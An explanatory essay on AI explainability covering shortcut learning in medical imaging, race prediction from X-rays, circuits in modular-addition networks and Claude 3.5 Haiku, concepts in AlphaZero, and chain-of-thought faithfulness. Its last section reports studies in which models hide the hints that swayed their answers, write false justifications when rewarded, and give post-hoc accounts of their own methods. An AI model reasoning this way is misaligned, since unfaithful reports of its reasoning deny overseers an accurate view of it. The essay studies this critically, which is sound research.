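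Asthma is hard to place in either category. It is a sound basis for predicting what will happen to patients who receive the usual care, but using it to decide who needs that care is dangerous. If doctors sent asthmatic patients home because the model rated them low-risk, those patients would lose the treatment that had made the prediction correct.

Chest tubes raise a similar problem. Doctors treat a pneumothorax, in which air collects between the lung and the chest wall, by inserting a tube to let the air out. Zech and colleagues note that many of the NIH's pneumothorax images show such a tube, which is easier to detect than the pneumothorax. A network that relied on the tube could miss untreated patients in an emergency department, whom doctors most need to find.

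### Testing for a shortcut

The usual first test is to run the network on data from a source it wasn't trained on. The score of the network trained on data from both Mount Sinai and the NIH fell from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana, which showed that the first score was inflated. But a shortcut and a real signal can contribute to the same answer. A score of 0.815 is still far better than chance, so the network had also learned something about pneumonia that carried over to Indiana.

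A model can do worse on outside data for reasons other than a shortcut, such as different patients or different labelling standards. Mount Sinai's labels, for example, counted an image as positive even if the radiologist had only raised pneumonia as a possibility. A model that relies on a shortcut can also do well on outside data, because hospitals everywhere treat pneumothorax with tubes that the model can detect instead of the condition. Many products reach the market without being tested on outside data. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* (Gichoya, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) cites a review of 151 imaging products cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, which found that only 34% had been validated at several named institutions.

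Another test is to compare only cases that share the suspected factor. In the invented example, the AUC within each hospital is 0.5, so the network does no better than chance among patients at the same hospital. This test needs no outside data, but it works only for factors that somebody has thought of and recorded, and each group may contain further divisions. Zech and colleagues found that a network could distinguish Mount Sinai's portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. Pneumonia rates were 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with black and white reversed, but the team noticed this only after looking through the images by hand.

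Researchers can also try to predict the answer from the suspected factor alone, as Zech and colleagues did when they scored 0.861 using only the hospital. If the factor predicts the answer poorly, it can't be the whole explanation for a network's good predictions. That conclusion applies only to the factor as recorded, though, and an image may show it in more detail than the records do. A high score shows that a shortcut was available, but the network may not have used it.

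The most direct test, which Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, is to alter the suspected feature and run the same network again. Removing the watermark from a horse photograph changes almost nothing else, so if the classifier then fails, it must have been relying on the watermark. Most shortcuts are harder to remove. Heat maps for Zech and colleagues' hospital-recognition network highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the X-ray. But on average, 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so covering the token would have left many other clues. Larger alterations can produce images unlike any in training, a problem that counterfactual images share.

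Researchers sometimes train a new network that can't use the feature. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) did this with the view, which is whether the X-rays passed through the patient from front to back or back to front. Technicians often take front-to-back images of patients too ill to stand, so the view can be a clue to how ill someone is. A pneumonia network trained not to use the view did better at outside hospitals than a standard one. This is good evidence that the view was a harmful shortcut in that data, but not that any particular older network relied on it.

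### Race in medical images

These tests have been hardest to interpret when the network predicts a patient's race. Radiologists don't learn to recognise race in an X-ray, and most assume it's nearly impossible. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The AUCs ranged from 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays and were 0.81 for mammograms. Chest X-ray networks did nearly as well at hospitals that had supplied none of their training data, with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.98, so they weren't merely recognising a hospital.

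The team then tested the obvious explanations. Body mass index (weight relative to height) gave an AUC of only 0.55 when used alone, breast density gave 0.54 and disease labels gave at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body size together reached 0.65. The model's AUC also stayed high within groups, at between 0.92 and 0.99 among patients of similar body mass index and about 0.94 among patients whose X-rays showed no disease.

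Removing features didn't isolate the source either. Networks could still predict race after the team clipped the brightest parts of the image, which include bone, and after a filter removed so much of the image that radiologists couldn't tell it was an X-ray. In most cases, networks did almost as well with a ninth of the image as with the whole. Many of these were new networks trained on the altered images, so the results show that information about race is spread throughout an X-ray. They don't show which part of it the original networks used.

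One result complicates Gichoya and colleagues' conclusion that stand-ins for race don't explain the predictions. When they trained a network on data in which every racial group had the same distribution of diseases, the AUC fell to 0.75, a figure the article lists but doesn't discuss. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, so the network may have done worse because it had less to learn from. If that isn't the reason, disease matters more to the predictions than the test on disease labels alone suggested.

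### Grey levels and scanner settings

Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, asked how much information about race remains in an X-ray without its spatial structure. They counted the pixels of each shade of grey and discarded the pixels' positions. Using only these counts, their best model distinguished Black patients from all others with a reported AUC of 0.77.

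That figure may be an error. The paper reports it with an accuracy of 68.5%, although answering "not Black" every time would have been right for about 75% of the images. Another model trained on the same data has nearly the reverse, an accuracy of 77.0% and an AUC of 0.68, so the two numbers may have been swapped. The data also had the two-hospital problem. Black patients accounted for 40% of the images from three medical centres but only 18% of those from a public collection, so a model that recognised only the source would get an AUC of 0.63.

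A more convincing result comes from 5,718 X-rays of male inpatients aged 60 to 80, taken on one scanner model with the same voltage and similar exposure. Grey levels still separated Black from White patients with an AUC of 0.69. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that the grey levels may partly reflect body size, since a larger body changes the mix of greys.

Burns and colleagues also gave networks whole images from that model of scanner. The networks' AUC was 0.99 whether or not the researchers held voltage and exposure constant, so these settings can't explain most of the accuracy, at least for these images.

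In *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024), William Lotter nevertheless found that how technicians take and process an X-ray influences a network's predictions of race. Sutariya and Petersen, in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026), cite his work as showing that the X-ray view is a major contributor. Lotter's findings cast doubt on Gichoya and colleagues' assumption that, in two of their datasets, hospitals imaged everyone the same way regardless of race. The results are still compatible, because a setting can shift a network's prediction even if most of the network's accuracy depends on something else.

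*RadDiff* (2026) goes further and attributes race prediction largely to "non-biological confounders". A confounder is a factor correlated with both the image and the answer, as the hospital was in the pneumonia example. But the paper's method describes in words how two sets of images differ, and a network doesn't necessarily rely on those differences.

### Age and sex as stand-ins for race

The strongest case for confounders comes from echocardiograms (heart ultrasound videos). Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, trained networks on videos from Stanford and tested them at Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles. The networks predicted sex with an AUC of 0.85, but race with an AUC of only 0.63 to 0.71. A simple model that used only patients' other illnesses, such as diabetes and kidney disease, distinguished White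 patients from the others with an AUC of 0.62.

The team then chose training patients so that race correlated with sex or age to varying degrees. At the extreme, all the White patients were men and all the others were women. Depending on the mix, the AUC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85, about as high as the network could score by recognising sex or age instead.

This shows that a network will use such a stand-in if the data contains one, but not that the original networks relied on it much. In the Cedars-Sinai data, 58.5% of White patients and 54.1% of Black patients were men. When the team matched the groups by sex, the AUC for recognising White patients fell only from 0.59 to 0.57. Other illnesses may matter more than sex. The signal in echocardiograms was weak to begin with, and Duffy and colleagues caution against extending their findings to other kinds of image.

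Bachina, Garin and colleagues (2023), in *Not So Black and White*, ran a similar test on chest X-rays, but they changed the test data instead of the network. At one extreme, all the White patients were men and all the others were women, and at the other extreme this was reversed. A network that used sex as a stand-in for race should do well at one extreme and fail at the other. The actual network's AUC fell from about 0.93 to 0.87, and to 0.85 in a similar test with age. These results suggest that sex and age make some difference but that most of the accuracy comes from something else, although Bachina and colleagues conclude that the network may mainly detect confounders.

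### How much of race prediction is explained

| What the prediction used | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.55 |
| Disease labels | at most 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body size together | 0.65 |
| Grey levels, with scanner, settings, age group and sex held fixed | 0.69 |
| Whole chest X-rays, at new hospitals | 0.91–0.98 |
| Whole chest X-rays, with scanner and settings held fixed | 0.99 |

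The figures come from different patients, and we can't add them together because the factors overlap. Still, no combination of named factors has come close to predicting as well as the whole image. The evidence rules out the simplest shortcuts, such as recognising the hospital, as the main explanation for the correct answers on chest X-rays. Many weak clues, including some that nobody has recorded, could together explain them.

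It isn't obvious what would count as a "real signal" for race. Gichoya and colleagues define race as a social category that depends on how people see themselves and how others see them. It is correlated with ancestry, where people live, what illnesses they get and how hospitals treat them. For pneumonia, we can distinguish inflamed lungs from the lettering in the corner of the X-ray, but for race, the supposed confounders may be the only signal. Duffy and colleagues warn that accurate predictions of race could wrongly suggest that races are distinct biological groups.

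For patients, it matters more whether a network trained to detect disease also uses race. Sutariya and Petersen trained such a network on chest X-rays, then replaced its last layer with one they trained to predict race, keeping the other layers frozen. The AUC was 0.64 on new images from the same collection and 0.62 on images from an outside one. These figures are much lower than Gichoya and colleagues' because the frozen layers had learned to detect disease and not race.

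They then tried to remove the information about race by preparing the images differently. Within the original collection, neither cropping the X-rays to a box around the lungs nor blanking out everything outside the lungs made much difference. On images from outside that collection, cropping reduced the AUC for race from 0.62 to 0.59 and hardly affected diagnosis. Blanking reduced it to 0.57 but also reduced the AUC for diagnosis, from 0.74 to 0.70.

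Even a high AUC from the new last layer wouldn't show that the network used race in its diagnoses, as Glocker, Jones and colleagues explain in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023). Suppose the frozen layers produce two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the original last layer calculates its disease score as x₁ + x₂. If x₁ − x₂ differs between racial groups, a new last layer can learn to subtract and will predict race well. But the original last layer gives two patients with the same sum the same disease score, whatever their values of x₁ − x₂. To find out whether the network uses race, researchers have to examine what the original last layer does with those numbers.

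## What does looking inside the network add?

A network that adds two numbers needs both of them, so an attribution would probably credit them about equally whether the network had worked out the sum or memorised a table of answers. To learn how the network combined the inputs, and not just which ones mattered, researchers have to follow the calculation through the layers. They look for a circuit, a set of connected internal components that together carry out an identifiable computation. They call this field mechanistic interpretability.

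Researchers start from the activations, the numbers that a network's units produce while it processes an input. Activations change with the input while the weights stay fixed, so researchers can run many inputs and look for patterns. They often use a probe, a small model trained to predict some property of the input from the activations in one layer. If the probe succeeds, that layer contains information about the property, but later layers may not use it. For example, a network that diagnoses chest X-rays could encode a patient's race without using it in the diagnosis.

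Researchers test an interpretation of a network's activations by changing those activations partway through the calculation and letting the rest of the network run. They can set a component to zero (called ablation), replace its value with the one the interpretation predicts, or copy in its value from a different input. If the interpretation is right, they should be able to predict the effect on the output. This method has the same weakness as altering an image, because a large enough change can put the network into a state that no real input would produce.

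### Adding by going round a circle

The best-understood example is clock arithmetic. Three hours after 11 o'clock is 2 o'clock, because the count starts again after 12. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12. Addition modulo p, for any positive whole number p, gives the remainder when the ordinary sum is divided by p.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to add modulo 113. They gave it 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right but most of the others wrong, as a network that had memorised its examples would. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this kind of delayed jump "grokking".

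Nanda worked out from the weights what the network had learned. It places each number on a circle, as on a clock face, and adds two numbers by adding their angles:

1. For a few whole numbers k, called frequencies, it turns a into cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p), and does the same for b.
2. It multiplies and adds these values to get the cosine and sine of 2πk(a + b)/p, using identities from school trigonometry such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
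3. It gives each candidate answer c the score Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), summed over the frequencies, and picks the highest.

A cosine is at most 1, and reaches 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns. That happens when a + b − c is a multiple of p, which makes c the right answer. If p = 5, a = 3 and b = 4, for example, the ordinary sum is 7, so the answer should be 2.

| Candidate c | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 2 | Total |
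|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 0 and 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

One frequency is enough to find the answer here, but a second widens the gap between the right answer and the wrong ones. That gap matters much more with p = 113, because the closest wrong answers score 0.998 on a single frequency. Different wrong answers come close on each frequency, so only the right answer scores well on all of them. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

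### Testing the reading

The first evidence was that the network's internal values rise and fall in regular waves as a and b change. Any pattern over the numbers 0 to 112 can be split into waves of 56 frequencies, and a table of memorised answers should be spread over most of them. The values representing a and b were concentrated on six of these frequencies, and the later layers made significant use of only five.

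Nanda and colleagues then checked the formulas. The weights that produce the final scores reduce almost entirely to ten directions (weighted sums of activations), one cosine and one sine for each frequency. The cosine or sine of the combined angle, which step 2 requires, accounted for between 93% and 98% of the variation in each sum. For 433 of the 512 individual units in the middle layer, a short formula using a single frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variation.

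A formula can fit well and still describe something the network doesn't use, so they also intervened on the network. The table gives its loss after each change (lower is better).

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 units with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten directions | 0.00000012 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the final scores | 0.00000007 |
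| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |

A network that gave all 113 answers the same probability would have a loss of about 4.73, so without the ten directions this network did worse than guessing. Removing everything else improved its performance. This is strong evidence that the reading is faithful, and few attributions have passed a comparable test. The reading is incomplete, since the five-frequency formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the final scores, but the rest seems to be clutter that slightly hurts the network.

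Looking inside also revealed learning that the test results didn't show. Nanda and colleagues repeated the ablations on copies of the network saved during training. The circuit formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while performance on new pairs hardly changed. Performance on those pairs jumped afterwards, as training removed what was left of the memorised answers.

In this example, explaining how the model gets its answers comes close to justifying them. Once we know the network scores candidates this way, we can see why the right answer gets the highest score for every pair, including pairs nobody has tried. This works because we already understand addition. Finding a procedure in a network wouldn't tell us why it was sound if we didn't already know.

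### Do all networks add this way?

A different network may reach the same answers by a different procedure. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. A standard transformer used the procedure above, which they call the Clock. They also trained a version with constant attention. Attention is the part of a transformer that controls how much each position in the input affects the others, and it can multiply values together, which the Clock requires. The altered network still placed the numbers on circles, but it combined them using a procedure they call the Pizza.

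The Pizza procedure takes the midpoint between the two numbers. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2 o'clock, and so does the midpoint between 12 and 4. Both pairs add up to 4 on the clock. Every pair that adds up to 4 has its midpoint on the line through the centre from 2 o'clock to 8 o'clock, and each other sum has its own line. The network therefore only has to identify which line the midpoint is on, or which slice of the pizza it falls in.

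This goes wrong when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 5 and 11 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 1 and 7, though the first pair adds up to 4 and the second to 8. With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. The formula for the score shows the problem:

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first factor shrinks towards zero as a and b approach opposite points, so the right answer's lead over the other answers shrinks too.

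Zhong and colleagues could therefore predict where the altered network would fail. When they kept only one of its circles, it got 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. With three circles, it got 91.4% right, because pairs that are opposite on one circle aren't opposite on the others. The standard transformer got every sum right with three circles, and with only one, its errors didn't depend on a − b.

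Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with settings between these two designs, and found a fairly sharp switch from one procedure to the other. Many networks used neither. Among transformers that reached perfect accuracy, only 34% of those with one layer arranged the numbers in circles, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. The others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, most of which they left unexplained. So even for a task simple enough for children to learn, we can infer little about how a network works from knowing that it is always right.

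Others think some of the variety is only apparent. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, analysed whole groups of units together across hundreds of circuits and concluded that networks with constant attention and those with ordinary attention use the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also argues for a shared procedure, in which each frequency roughly narrows down the answer and several together determine it.

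Both sides can be right, since they describe the calculation at different levels of detail. The broader description, that these networks add "by combining several circles", may cover them all. Zhong and colleagues' distinction lets us work out which sums a damaged network will get wrong, which the broader description doesn't. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) gives some support to the broader description, because it found the same trigonometric identities in a very different design, an image generator that had learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

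Analysts may also fail to find a readable procedure because they analysed the network in the wrong way. Networks can learn multiplication modulo p as well, but earlier analyses found every frequency in use, so the method looked far messier. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that those researchers had split the patterns into the wrong kind of waves. If we list the numbers in a suitable order, multiplication turns into addition. Modulo 5, for instance, the powers of 2 run 1, 2, 4, 3 and then repeat. To multiply 3 by 4, we add their places in the list, counting from zero: 3 + 2 = 5. The list repeats every four places, so place 5 is the same as place 1, which holds the number 2. This is correct, since 12 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. When the network's values are analysed in this order, they are concentrated on a few frequencies again. The analysts needed to know the right mathematics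 before they could see that the network was using it, so they may be unable to recognise a method that people haven't discovered.

### Two routes to 95

Language models are far larger and have no single task, so nobody can check them unit by unit. The best-known attempt to find circuits in one is Anthropic's study of its own model Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025).

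The researchers first trained a substitute for part of the network. It imitates the original's calculations with about 30 million components, only a few of which are active at any time. They label each component by looking at the texts that activate it. If these are all about Texas, they label it "Texas". For a given prompt, they then draw a graph of which components raised or lowered which others on the way to the answer. Because the substitute is imperfect, the graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, so they test it by changing the corresponding activations in that model.

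For the sum 36 + 59, the graph showed two parallel paths. One estimated the answer at around 92. The other worked out the last digit exactly, using a component that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 and indicates a sum ending in 5. The only number ending in 5 within five of 92 is 95, so the estimate can be quite rough and the answer still correct.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. This is a good justification, since anyone can follow the steps and confirm the answer. But it appears wrong as an explanation of what the model did, because nothing in the graph corresponds to carrying the 1. The model probably learned to describe addition from people's descriptions, and separately learned to add by whatever method reduced its errors.

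The second example is a question that takes two steps. The researchers asked the model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". A person who didn't already know the answer would work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. The model might instead have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin, which appear together in many texts.

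The graph contained both routes. "Dallas" activated components for Texas, which combined with components for "capital" to favour "Austin", but a weaker link also ran straight from Dallas to Austin. To test the longer route, the researchers suppressed the Texas components and put in the ones for California. The model then answered "Sacramento". The prompt still mentioned Dallas, so no association with that name could have produced this answer. When the researchers swapped in components for other places, the model answered with those places' capitals too, including Constantinople for the Byzantine Empire.

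### Is that reasoning?

The Dallas experiment tests whether the model reasons, in the sense of going through intermediate steps that determine its answer. When the researchers changed the intermediate step but not the question, the answer changed to the one the new step implies. By this standard, the model did reason its way to Austin, though the direct link shows that it was also partly remembering.

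This standard is low, since the modular addition networks meet it but so does a pocket calculator, which few people would say can reason. A stricter standard might require that a model can use the same step for different purposes. The addition example includes a little evidence of this. The component for "6 plus 9" was also active in texts that contain no written sum, such as a list of references in which the year of publication follows from a journal's founding date and volume number. This makes the component more useful than a memorised answer to one question. It doesn't show that the model can judge whether its steps are any good, which many people would also require before calling what it does reasoning.

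We also don't know how typical these examples are. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The examples they published are successes. On the other three-quarters of the prompts, the model may be taking the same sort of steps in a form the method can't detect, or doing something much less orderly. The multiplication networks suggest that we shouldn't assume it is less orderly.

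The claim that the model has a component for Texas may also partly reflect the tool used to find it. Biderman and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders, a closely related tool for splitting activations into readable parts, can find different parts when researchers retrain them from another random start. They also point out that most studies of circuits examine a single model, so researchers usually don't know whether a circuit also exists in the next size up or in a retrained copy. The intervention on Texas is still valid evidence because it changed what the original model did.

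### Looking for chess ideas that people lack

In all these cases, researchers recognised what they found because they already knew trigonometry or geography. The interesting part of a surprising answer may be something nobody knows yet. Chess is a good place to look for such knowledge because AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo, learned the game only by playing against itself and became stronger than any person.

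McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's activations. They found patterns that correspond closely to many of these concepts, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. This suggests that at least some of its play rests on ideas a chess teacher would recognise. But such a search can find only concepts that researchers can already name.

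Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for knowledge that humans lack in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), and they give move 37 as the best-known example of such knowledge. They treat a concept as a direction v in the activations of one layer, which is a list of weights, one for each activation. The weighted sum v · z measures how strongly a position with activations z shows the concept.

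To find directions without naming them first, they used AlphaZero's search, which compares lines of play much as AlphaGo's does. Schut and colleagues assumed that AlphaZero often prefers a line because some concept is more present there. For each pair of lines, they looked for the smallest v that satisfies

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every move t,

where z⁺ comes from the preferred line and z⁻ from a weaker one. "Smallest" means that the sizes of the weights have the lowest possible total, which pushes most of them to zero. In practice, the left side has to be greater by some margin, because a list of zeros would satisfy the inequality as it stands. This is a convex optimisation problem, a kind that computers can solve reliably, since any solution that can't be improved by small changes is the best one overall.

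In a layer with only three activations, the preferred line's activations might exceed the weaker line's by (1, 0, −3) after the first move and by (1, 2, 3) after the second. If the margin is 1, the smallest solution is v = (1, 0, 0). The third activation differs more, but it is lower after the first move and higher after the second, so it can't be the reason for preferring the line throughout. Schut and colleagues used layers with 16,384 activations, so they narrowed down the possible directions by adding comparisons with lines that branch off later. They also reversed the method to find concepts that AlphaZero was avoiding.

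### Filtering for ideas worth teaching

Many of these directions would have been useless because they applied to only one position or represented an idea people already knew, so Schut and colleagues filtered them.

The researchers first filtered out concepts that another network couldn't learn. For each concept, they collected positions in which the same direction separated the preferred line from a weaker one. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. In the examples they show, the student quickly reached a level that would have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 rounds of ordinary training. It learned much less from random positions in AlphaZero's own games. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.

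The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers had already limited the search to positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, so that simple ideas would seldom turn up. For this filter, they passed grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's games through the network and found the main directions in which the activations varied in each set. They kept a concept only if they could always reconstruct it more accurately from AlphaZero's directions than from the same number of human ones. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. At these rates, 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

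The novelty score shows that a pattern is less typical of human games than of AlphaZero's, but humans may still know the idea. A grandmaster might seldom get the chance to play it, or might avoid it because it's too risky with limited time.

The tests also provide more evidence about the positions than about the network. If a student improves, the positions have something useful in common, but AlphaZero might still choose its moves there for other reasons. A more direct test is to amplify a direction inside the network and see whether its moves change. An earlier preprint by Schut, Tomasev and colleagues, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), includes such a test, but the main text of the published article relies on teaching.

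### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the surviving concepts to four of the world's top grandmasters, whom they describe as current and former world champions. Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, and no two had the same set. They first attempted four puzzles per concept without help. Next they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and the lines it had calculated. Finally they attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles belonged together or what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

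In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king, so the extra bishop move isn't wasted. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. If the pawn had not advanced, White would be lost. This comparison justifies the move, and a chess player can check it without knowing anything about AlphaZero's activations.

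| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

All four grandmasters improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. But nearly half of the extra correct answers came from the first grandmaster, and the fourth gained only one puzzle. With only four puzzles per concept at each stage, an easier set in the final round could account for a gain of that size.

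Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Even the least scattered set of changes that fits those counts and the total gives a standard error of about 0.32. The gain would still pass the usual test of statistical significance at that value, but not if the changes were somewhat more scattered. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

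The lack of a control group is a bigger problem than the small sample. After an hour with AlphaZero's solutions, a strong player might just learn to distrust the natural move and look for a stranger one. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think players at this level are less susceptible because they look for unusual ideas anyway. It is still hard to dismiss, because in their own experiments, student networks trained on one concept's positions also got better at random positions, so the networks learned something more general than the concept.

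The researchers had a comparison for the network, using students that trained on random positions, but they had none for the grandmasters. They could have made one without recruiting more world champions, by giving each grandmaster some final puzzles from concepts he or she had not studied. If scores on those puzzles had risen as much as scores on the studied concepts, the grandmasters would have learned AlphaZero's general style and not the particular ideas the researchers had found inside it.

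Even if the grandmasters did learn the concepts, nobody has clearly described them. Schut and colleagues describe the one behind the bishop puzzle as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term and defensive goals, which could also apply to much other good chess. They acknowledge that it isn't clear what the concept's examples have in common for AlphaZero. The grandmaster who studied it solved none of the four puzzles beforehand and two of the four new ones afterwards, and called one of the key ideas "not natural".

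## Does a model's written reasoning show how it reached its answer?

Unlike AlphaZero, a language model can write out reasons for its answers. Researchers call the text a model writes before its final answer a chain of thought, and many treat it as an explanation of the model. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also presented them as a way to interpret the model, as did 16 of 42 papers on medical AI.

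A model writes one token at a time. To choose each token, it runs all the text so far through its layers, including what it has just written. To multiply 17 by 24, it might write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then add them to get 408, in which case the written steps are part of how it reached the answer. Without those steps, it would have to reach 408 in a single pass through a fixed number of layers.

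The text can also be a partial record, if the model uses the written steps but was influenced in writing them by something it doesn't mention. Or it can be an explanation made up to fit an answer the model had already settled on, if the model would have answered 408 whatever it wrote. Claude's description of carrying the 1 seems to have been this kind of explanation, though Claude gave it after answering.

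People's explanations of their own decisions can also be wrong. Peter Norvig, then a research director at Google, remarked in 2017 that people asked about a decision produce an explanation afterwards, and it may not be the true one. This is a good reason not to expect perfect explanations from models, but it doesn't make them more reliable.

### Planting a hint

The usual test of a chain of thought has four steps:

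1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer, say B.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer changes to C.
4. Count how often the text in those cases mentions the hint.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) made this kind of test well known. In one version, the right answer to every sample question in the prompt was (A). Such cues lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by up to 36 percentage points, and the models' written reasoning almost never mentioned them.

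*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) repeated the test on models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The researchers also rewarded models for choosing the wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to follow the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. They often wrote false justifications instead, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026).

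Those percentages depend heavily on the details of the test. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) put 498 questions to 12 models with public weights and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's figure. Young's hints were more explicit, his standard for a mention was broader, and the model may have been updated in the meantime. A model's number of active weights hardly predicted its score.

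Young also scored the same texts in two ways. One method searched for telltale words such as "professor" and sent only unclear cases to a panel of three models. The other asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the reasoning depended on the hint.

| Hint | Word search and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
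| An answer key in the question's metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| A stolen answer key | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but in almost half the cases the text didn't present his opinion as a reason for the answer.

Some answers may have changed by chance, in which case written reasoning that didn't mention the hint was not leaving out a cause. In a sixth version of the test, Young only reordered the choices, and 186 answers still moved to the target. If about as many moved by chance when the hint was a supposed earlier answer, they would make up more than a quarter of the 650 cases counted there.

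Someone who reads only a model's final answer would seldom learn about the hint. In a rough keyword count, the chains of thought mentioned the hint about 87.5% of the time and the final answers only 28.6%. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the information, but final answers usually leave out most of the working anyway.

### An omitted cause and a false one

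Suppose the professor's remark leads a model to consider C first, and the model then writes an argument for C and bases its answer on that argument. The text omits one cause, the remark, but the reasons it gives did help produce the answer. Now suppose the remark alone determined the answer, and the model would have chosen C whatever it wrote. The same argument would then give a false cause. We can't distinguish these cases by reading the argument or by counting mentions of the hint.

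In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) gave hints to three small models, and the usual test marked at least 80% of the resulting reasoning texts as unfaithful. They then replaced each of those texts with three dots and asked for the answer again. The answer changed more than 20% of the time in many of their experiments, and 60% of the time in one, so the text had affected the answer even without mentioning the hint. They also estimated that some of a hint's effect passed through the written steps even when those steps never referred to it.

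Another of their arguments is weaker. They asked each question many times and found that one model had nearly a 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once in 16 attempts. They take this as a sign that the texts that don't mention the professor were merely incomplete. But a model that mentions the professor only 13% of the time would reach 89% over 16 independent attempts, and users normally see only one attempt.

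### Contradictions in ordinary questions

Planted hints are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, 2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without them. They asked models 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", whose correct answers are always opposite.

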